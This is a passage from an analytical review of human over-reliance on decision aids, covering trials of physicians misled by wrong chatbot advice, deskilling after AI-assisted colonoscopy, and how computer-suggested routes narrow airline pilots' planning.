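| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covers the diagnoses a physician considered, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The differences in the last column come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

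The main outcome overlaps considerably with the outcome for the top diagnosis. The plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave the best top diagnosis two points, less than a tenth of the total. In the later record that MedPath reproduces, the same answer earns 18 points, which appears to be about 60% of the total. The main result therefore largely repeats the result for the top diagnosis and is a weaker measure of how wrong advice affected the rest of the physicians' reasoning.

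About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The harm occurred even though physicians could ignore the chatbot. Those who never consulted it presumably reduced the average effect.

The averages cover all six vignettes, including the three for which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted difference on the three altered vignettes would be twice as large, or 28 points for the reasoning score and about 37 for the top diagnosis. Scores also varied more among physicians who received errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if they did well on some vignettes and badly on others.

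This estimate would be too high if the errors also lowered physicians' scores on the unaltered vignettes. A physician who noticed the invented electromyogram might have distrusted good advice later or run short of time after checking it. Part of the gap would then reflect under-reliance. Separate scores for altered and unaltered vignettes would distinguish under-reliance from over-reliance.

### What the trial shows about training

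The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. But as Bihorac points out, every participant took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse or about the same. They might even have done better, since a course that teaches people to get useful answers from a chatbot could also encourage them to rely on it.

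The trial also had no group without advice, so its results don't establish whether the physicians who received errors would have done better alone. If the groups did equally well on the unaltered vignettes, the raw scores imply an average of about 85% after right advice and 62% after wrong advice. By the break-even formula for imperfect aids, physicians who would score 70% unaided would then benefit from a chatbot that was right in more than about 36% of cases, but those who would score 80% unaided would need one that was right in more than about 79%.

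*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* did include physicians without AI advice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for those who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Qazi's team ran an earlier trial that did include physicians without a chatbot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six vignettes each. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

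The 42.6% cannot supply the figure missing from the later trial. Physicians with the same training and unaltered advice from the same model scored 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other, so the vignettes, the scoring or the participants must have differed. The earlier result still matters when weighing benefit against harm, because it shows a large benefit from a chatbot that makes its ordinary errors.

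The earlier trial did not test training either, because all its participants had taken a course. Its conclusion that AI education is critical, and the statement from LUMS that training is essential, are recommendations. They have some indirect support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Training may explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained so much more. But the studies also used different models and physicians, and a group that scores 42.6% unaided has plenty of room to improve.

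### Whether a colleague's mistake would mislead as much

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians too. The Lahore trial compared good and bad advice from one source, so it measured the harm of bad advice in general. A neurologist who confidently named ALS might have misled just as many physicians. If so, the result is weak evidence that physicians are especially susceptible to wrong advice from machines.

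Some evidence supports the objection. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Similar adoption overall makes a large difference in the adoption of wrong advice less likely, but does not prove there is none.

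An experiment on personnel selection is a closer test. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 university students assessed résumés with advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice. Their average performance was 72.7% with correct advice, 68.2% with none and 57.6% with incorrect advice. Averaged over correct and incorrect advice, it was 67.4% when the advice came from an AI and 70.4% when it came from a human. Incorrect advice clearly lowered performance, while the source of the advice seems to have mattered much less. However, the students had little experience of hiring, and a physician's relationship with a specialist may be different.

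To isolate a machine-specific effect, researchers would have to give physicians identical advice and tell a random half that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a specialist. They would also need a group with no advice. Let *h* be the harm from wrong advice, meaning the average score without advice minus the average score after wrong advice. The machine-specific part is

*h*(AI) − *h*(specialist).

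If wrong advice lowers physicians' scores by 20 points when they attribute it to an AI and by 15 when they attribute it to a specialist, five points of the drop are due to the AI label. Using identical wording for both would remove any effect of a chatbot's own style, so to measure that effect the researchers would also need a comparison with advice written by specialists.

The same experiment could test training by randomly assigning some physicians to take the course afterwards. The protection the course offers is *h*(untrained) − *h*(trained). Researchers would also need to measure the benefit from right advice, because a course that merely made physicians suspicious could reduce the benefit as well as the harm.

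Such an experiment would have to be large. The Lahore team planned for 50 physicians to detect an eight-point difference between two groups, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Detecting that one such difference is eight points larger than another would take roughly four times as many physicians, or about 200.

### When physicians should defer

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also propose four zones for collaboration between physicians and AI, based on which of the two is more accurate and whether they tend to fail on different cases.

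Simple arithmetic shows why both matter. Suppose a physician is right in 75% of cases and an AI in 85%. If the AI is wrong only in cases the physician also gets wrong, choosing between their answers cannot exceed 85% accuracy, and the physician may as well accept the AI's answer every time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% of cases, so a physician who always knew which answer to choose would be right about 96% of the time. The table shows the result for each combination.

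| | Errors mostly on the same cases | Errors mostly on different cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | Accepting the AI's answer works best | The AI's answer is a good default, and the physician can correct some of its errors |
| Physician more accurate | The AI adds little | The AI can catch some of the physician's errors |

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* comes close to the upper left of the table. Clinicians diagnosed images of the middle ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted its recommendation and in 31.7% of those where they rejected it. Even professors of otology were right in only 42.3% of their rejections. The clinicians chose which recommendations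 to reject, so the rejected cases may have been harder, but deferring more often would probably have improved their results.

After seeing the AI's output, the clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 46 right ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's diagnosis had matched their correct first one, so deference to the AI cannot explain the error. A count of negative consultations would still include all 46.

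The earlier Lahore trial fits the upper right. GPT-4o alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. But physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Physicians would have scored higher on average if they had always accepted the model's answer, and higher still if they could tell when to overrule it.

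This is hard to do in practice. According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened results when the model was better. People have some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, since Jackson and colleagues cite studies in which users agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones. Training is most useful if it strengthens this ability. A physician also has to know which part of the table applies, which may differ between common and rare diseases even for the same chatbot.

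### When patient outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians might learn a system's limits by using it, if they can see how their patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each type of patient.

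In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the researchers took 50 as the correct rating. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, again whatever their label, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
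| Useless drug: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 10 fewer of the 30 patients falsely labelled less sensitive than of the other 30. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more patients would have stayed ill because of their label.

Physicians in the first experiment saw only limited evidence against the labels. On average, they saw the drug's effect on about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. If recoveries came at random, the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates between groups of these sizes would be about 28 percentage points. A careful statistician could have ruled out a very large difference in sensitivity, but not a moderate one.

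The high ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse in this way. Its physicians treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and similar shares of both groups recovered, which is enough evidence to reject those ratings. However, many physicians may have misunderstood the question and rated how often treated patients got better, without comparing them with the untreated. In both experiments, the average rating for patients labelled highly sensitive was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This misunderstanding would explain the high ratings, but not the 20-point gap between the two labels.

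The label also made physicians less likely to discover that it was wrong, because they gave the drug to fewer of the patients it was supposed to help less. Physicians who gave it to more of these patients rated it as more effective for them (the correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second), although those who already believed in the drug may have used it more.

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who trusted the AI more to follow its labels more closely. They tested this in the first experiment, where neither the AI's perceived reliability nor physicians' general attitudes towards AI had a significant effect on treatment. Training that changes only what physicians say they think of AI might therefore leave their decisions unchanged.

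The researchers accept that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. With real patients, they would also have had a medical history, test results and more than two options.

The experiments do not show whether the effect is specific to machines, because nobody received the same labels from a human. The same team had already found this pattern among internet volunteers who were not told that the classification came from an AI. This fits the objection that people follow wrong information from many sources.

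### Practice with failures

No single patient's outcome in those experiments proved the AI wrong, so the physicians had to infer its failure from recovery rates. Training can make failures much more obvious. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested such training with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair.

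All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the 10 faults during training. After each training unit, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults, so those who had trained with the faulty aid could not overlook its failures.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group seems to have learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning. Each group had only about a dozen students, but a gap of 62 points is hard to attribute to chance.

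The training had no effect on commission errors. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, split almost equally between the groups. Students who caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. About one in five of the students who made the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to disprove the diagnosis.

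An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the opposite pattern. After seeing false diagnoses during training, its participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but monitored the system no more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every main function. If people learn to distrust chatbots in the same way, a physician who has practised spotting invented test results may still overlook a diagnosis the chatbot omits.

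These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experiencing an aid's failures greatly reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it, while a warning alone did much less. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, likewise found that failures of an aid had stronger effects than good experiences with it. But the simulations revealed failures quickly, while a physician may not learn for months, if at all, that a diagnosis was wrong.

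Medical schools have started to offer practice with chatbots. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Weaker students gained the most.

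Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings alone are weak evidence, since a student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot should call it influential whether the change helped or hurt. That 26 students did worse is better evidence, although some might have changed their minds without a chatbot.

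The exercise measured how students responded to a chatbot after a lecture. It had no comparison group that went without the lecture and no later test of whether the practice made students more careful. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion, but its effect is unknown. *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* proposes a broader course, in which students would learn to classify AI tools, interpret measures of their accuracy, judge how well they have been validated and look for bias. The Lahore result is a reason to test this course before relying on it.

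The way a chatbot teaches may also matter. Bihorac describes an experiment with fourth-year medical students in China in which one chatbot gave answers on request and another gave no answers but asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, the students diagnosed one difficult case alone. Of those who had started with the questioning chatbot, 24.6% were right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students who entered the experiment, and a single case is a narrow test. The results suggest that an aid designed to widen students' thinking can improve the diagnoses they make on their own, but the researchers did not test whether those students would resist wrong advice.

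A later trial from Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether signals shown with a chatbot's advice could help physicians who already had AI training.

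## Colonoscopy: attention and skill when AI detects polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while checking the lining on a screen for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them during the examination prevents some cancers. The image keeps moving, so a polyp may be visible only briefly.

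Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and some systems also sound a tone. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it, so the software works as a widening aid as long as endoscopists keep searching for themselves. The software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows.

The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones. The rate also leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can become cancerous.

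### Detection with the aid switched on

More than 40 randomised trials have shown that these systems help endoscopists find more polyps, although results from ordinary practice vary more, according to *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the aid and 40.4% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis of 20 trials found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points.

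It is unclear how much AI helps experienced endoscopists. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies had a detection rate of 59.9% with AI and 47.3% without it. A German trial tested ten endoscopists who had each performed more than 10,000. According to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*, their detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

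*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes the largest test in ordinary practice, which covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without them. The devices did not increase the detection of sessile serrated lesions.

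The benefit may also wear off during a working day. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a study of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, the adenoma detection rate with AI was 49.9% in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% throughout. Tired endoscopists may have stopped paying attention to the AI's boxes, but nobody measured their attention directly.

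No randomised trial has yet shown that the aid reduces bowel cancer, according to *Bridging the precancerous gap in colorectal cancer*. In an observational study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements in care over the same years could explain part of the difference.

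### Three possible harms

An endoscopist can follow an incorrect AI mark, search less widely while the AI is on, or perform worse after it is removed. These effects can occur separately, and showing each one requires different evidence.

| Effect | State of the aid | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong mark | On | Normal tissue mistaken for a polyp because of a box |
| Searching less widely | On | Narrower gaze, and more missed polyps among those the aid leaves unmarked |
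| Performing worse without the aid | Off | Lower unaided detection after a period of AI use than without such use |

An endoscopist who follows a wrong mark makes a commission error. *Bridging the precancerous gap in colorectal cancer* reports that endoscopists using the aid remove about 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancer. These removals take time and carry some risk, but not all of them result from automation bias, because the software may have correctly marked a harmless polyp that the endoscopist then removed as a precaution.

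### Where endoscopists look

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of ten novices and 11 experienced participants as they watched recorded colonoscopies. They watched 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes marking suspected polyps and once without. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained only false alarms.

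The participants' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm per video with the boxes and 249 cm without them. In the videos without polyps, the distance fell from 369 to 330 cm, about 11%. Participants also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often with the boxes, in a median of six videos instead of four, which is direct evidence that they followed wrong marks. The software detected polyps in a median of 1.16 seconds, but participants took just under three seconds with or without it.

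Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps both with and without the boxes. With so few polyps to miss, the experiment could hardly have detected harm from a narrower gaze. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants moved their eyes less because they were waiting for a box to appear. This is plausible, but the recordings show only where people looked, not why.

Less eye movement does not always mean a worse search. In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) analysed 158 live colonoscopies by five experts. The experts' eyes moved more slowly on average in examinations where they found an adenoma than in those where they did not (29.9 compared with 33.3 pixels every 30 milliseconds). They also spent more of the time looking at the bottom edge of the screen (13.7% compared with 9.6%). Where the experts look may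 therefore matter more than how far their eyes move.

The best evidence that gaze affects detection comes from EYE-SIGHT, a randomised Japanese trial described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*. Eighteen endoscopists examined 400 patients while a device tracked their eyes. In the intervention group, a high tone sounded when the endoscopist looked at the outer parts of the screen and a low tone when they did not. In the control group, a continuous tone sounded regardless of gaze.

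Endoscopists who received the feedback spent 33.7% of the time looking at the outer areas, compared with 25.8% in the control group, and their adenoma detection rate was 53.3%, compared with 39.2%. Both groups took about the same time. Endoscopists who had seldom looked at the outer areas improved the most, while those who already looked there often did not improve. The feedback did not increase detection of advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions.

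EYE-SIGHT tested a clear example of a widening aid, because the tones directed endoscopists' attention to neglected areas without telling them where a polyp was. The result suggests that a narrow gaze can cause missed adenomas, although the tones may also have made endoscopists more alert. It does not show that detection boxes cause misses in this way, because so far narrower gaze is only known to accompany their use.

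To establish the link, researchers would have to randomise the use of boxes, track gaze and have a second endoscopist look for polyps that the first one missed. They would also need to know whether the first endoscopist had looked at each missed polyp, because narrower gaze can directly cause a miss only if the endoscopist never looked at the polyp. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* classes such misses as gaze errors, and as cognitive errors those where the person looked at the polyp but did not recognise it.

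Eye-tracking recordings from live procedures are starting to appear. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) includes 43 live segments with AI and 37 without. A Dutch study of gaze during live colonoscopy finished in November 2024 with 52 patients, according to the trial database (Syfrah, 2022), but its results are apparently still unpublished.

### The Polish study

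Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether the system was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those performed on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

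| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the fall was mainly in less dangerous growths.

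The rate with AI on was also about three points below the original rate, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the endoscopists' skill had not declined and the aid had added the usual eight points, the rate would have been about 36%. Either the endoscopists searched less well even with the aid on, or something else made adenomas harder to find or less common after the aid was introduced.

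### Other explanations for the fall

The patients may have differed. Those examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The adjusted analysis grouped patients by age only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the analysis separated only those with alarm symptoms from everyone else.

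The reason for a colonoscopy can greatly affect how often polyps are found. In a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms. Detection in the Polish study, however, fell at all four centres and in every recorded referral category, which counts against this explanation, although the falls within categories were too small to be conclusive.

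Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out, in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Hurried endoscopists could find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. However, these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The endoscopists' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. The suspension also strengthens the objection about patient mix, because patients from the waiting list may have had less urgent problems.

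Chance may have exaggerated the fall. One centre's detection rate was unusually high before AI, at 39.7%, and fell to 27.6% afterwards. Rates that are high partly by luck tend to drop at the next measurement, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have happened here. Without that centre, the published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the confidence interval just includes no change. Removing the centre with the largest fall is bound to weaken the result, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it shows how much the result depends on one centre.

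The study also had no comparison centre without AI, so it cannot rule out a general trend over time. Budzyń and colleagues consider such a trend unlikely because the skills of very experienced endoscopists should not change much in a few months. The same argument counts against a loss of skill due to AI. A change in motivation or attention on AI-free days fits the short period better, and the researchers suggest that endoscopists may have become less focused when working without AI.

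In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also repeated a concern that if using AI weakens unaided performance, trials in which the same endoscopists work with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. The study of US veterans' hospitals avoids this problem because its control facilities had no devices. The detection rate at facilities with devices still rose by about five points relative to the controls, so an artificially weak control group cannot explain the whole benefit.

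### Later studies of unaided performance

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
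| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the result for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and some inexperienced endoscopists performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced group gained nothing from the aid while it was on. If they had paid little attention to it, they would have relied on it little, and removing it would have had little effect on them.

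Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less convincing. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without over three years at one Japanese hospital, where half the rooms had the system. The endoscopists worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had started with high detection rates improved.

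Over three years, ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill. The patients were also not randomly assigned. The group without AI had 31 invasive cancers and the AI group had 16, a gap the researchers attribute to unmeasured differences between patients. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they conclude that studies of skill loss have varied too much to settle the question. The evidence so far makes a large, universal loss of skill unlikely, but a smaller or temporary effect is still possible.

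Doctors who learn with the aid may never learn to find polyps without it. An editorial that Calafiore quotes warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide their poor skills until someone removes it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found instead that trainees who had learned with AI later had better quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that trainees detected more adenomas with the aid, but identifies the aid's effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research.

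### Practice and monitoring without the aid

A loss of unaided skill would matter less if the aid were always available and reliable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, compare AI to calculators and autopilots. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool handles it and focus on other tasks instead. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on exposing parts of the bowel hidden behind folds. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the aid is missing or wrong.

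Simple arithmetic shows how much availability matters. Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, both relative to the rate before AI. If *s* is the share of colonoscopies performed with the aid, overall detection improves only if

8.1 × *s* > 6.0 × (1 − *s*),

which means that the aid must be on in more than 43% of colonoscopies. If the trials measured the 8.1 points against endoscopists whose unaided performance had already fallen by 6.0, the true gain is only 2.1 points and the threshold rises to 74%. Both figures assume that the Polish result reflects a real effect of AI, which is uncertain.

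Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose such sessions for trainees, along with structured competence tests and teaching on sessile serrated lesions. No study has compared endoscopists with and without scheduled unaided practice, so it is unknown whether such practice preserves skill.

The evidence is mixed on whether doing some colonoscopies without AI preserves skill. In Poland, endoscopists performed 47% of the later colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection fell. In Japan, performance was stable or improved with a similar mixture. If AI caused the fall in Poland, switching it off on some days does not prevent the loss. Practice may also need feedback on missed polyps. The gaze feedback in EYE-SIGHT improved detection, but the trial did not examine whether it prevents skill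 loss or whether the improvement lasts after the tones stop.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track detection with and without AI as separate indicators, because a combined rate can rise while unaided performance falls. But individual endoscopists' rates are noisy. With a typical rate of about 25%, 100 colonoscopies give a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and another 820 afterwards. Hospitals could detect such a fall sooner by pooling their endoscopists' results, but then they could not tell who needed more practice.

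## Flight planning: how a suggested route changes what pilots consider

Rerouting an aircraft around a storm has no single right answer, unlike deciding whether the tissue marked by a polyp detector is a polyp. The planner must work out which of many routes are possible before choosing one, and must weigh safety, fuel, time and passengers' comfort using weather forecasts that may be wrong. Pilots share this work with air traffic controllers and with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground.

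Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how computer-generated routes affect pilots' planning. They built a planning system with two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, its route and either the current weather or a one-hour forecast. The other showed the altitude, fuel and turbulence for each leg. Pilots could keep up to four routes and compare their arrival times and remaining fuel.

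Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, took part. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** Pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigational point after another, and the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Constraints:** Pilots could also set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
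- **Automatic:** Pilots had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case opened. The suggestion avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

All three versions gave access to the same weather and flight data. After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
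|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: developed routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the computer's side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: developed routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: developed more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the computer's side of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |
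| Case 4: developed more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Building a route one leg at a time

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too high to fly over blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots chose to go north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 chose that route. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose the same one, while six stayed farther from the storms.

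The sketchers never saw the computer's route, so they could not have rejected it. With so many possible routes, it would have been surprising if most of them had drawn exactly the same one. But why so many of them kept a greater distance still needs explaining.

Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one point north of the storm, where a pilot could keep flying east or start turning south towards Chicago. Sketchers had to choose the next leg themselves, so they zoomed in on that part of the map and saw that the southern leg passed near the edge of the forecast storm. This led them to consider what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast, and they chose the more cautious leg.

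Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. Every sketcher displayed the network of airways that pilots use to choose individual legs, but only half of the automatic group did. These pilots did check the route. One noted that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and another looked for turbulence and precipitation along it. But such checks compare the route with the forecast, so they cannot show what happens if the forecast is wrong.

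This explanation is based on what the pilots said and which displays they opened. To test it directly, researchers could give some pilots a suggested route together with the close-up and see whether they became as cautious as the sketchers. The differences in behaviour are clearer than their cause. The differences in final routes and in how many pilots developed routes on both sides of the storm were both statistically significant.

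Nobody made a serious mistake in Case 1. The researchers considered both the computer's route and the more cautious ones reasonable. The sketching version also had a drawback, because two of its users left the original route later than they could have and burned more fuel.

### The cost of searching without help

Case 2 shows this drawback more clearly. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, another line of storms lay across the route. The detours to the north and south were nearly equal in length, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one of the 20 other pilots. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

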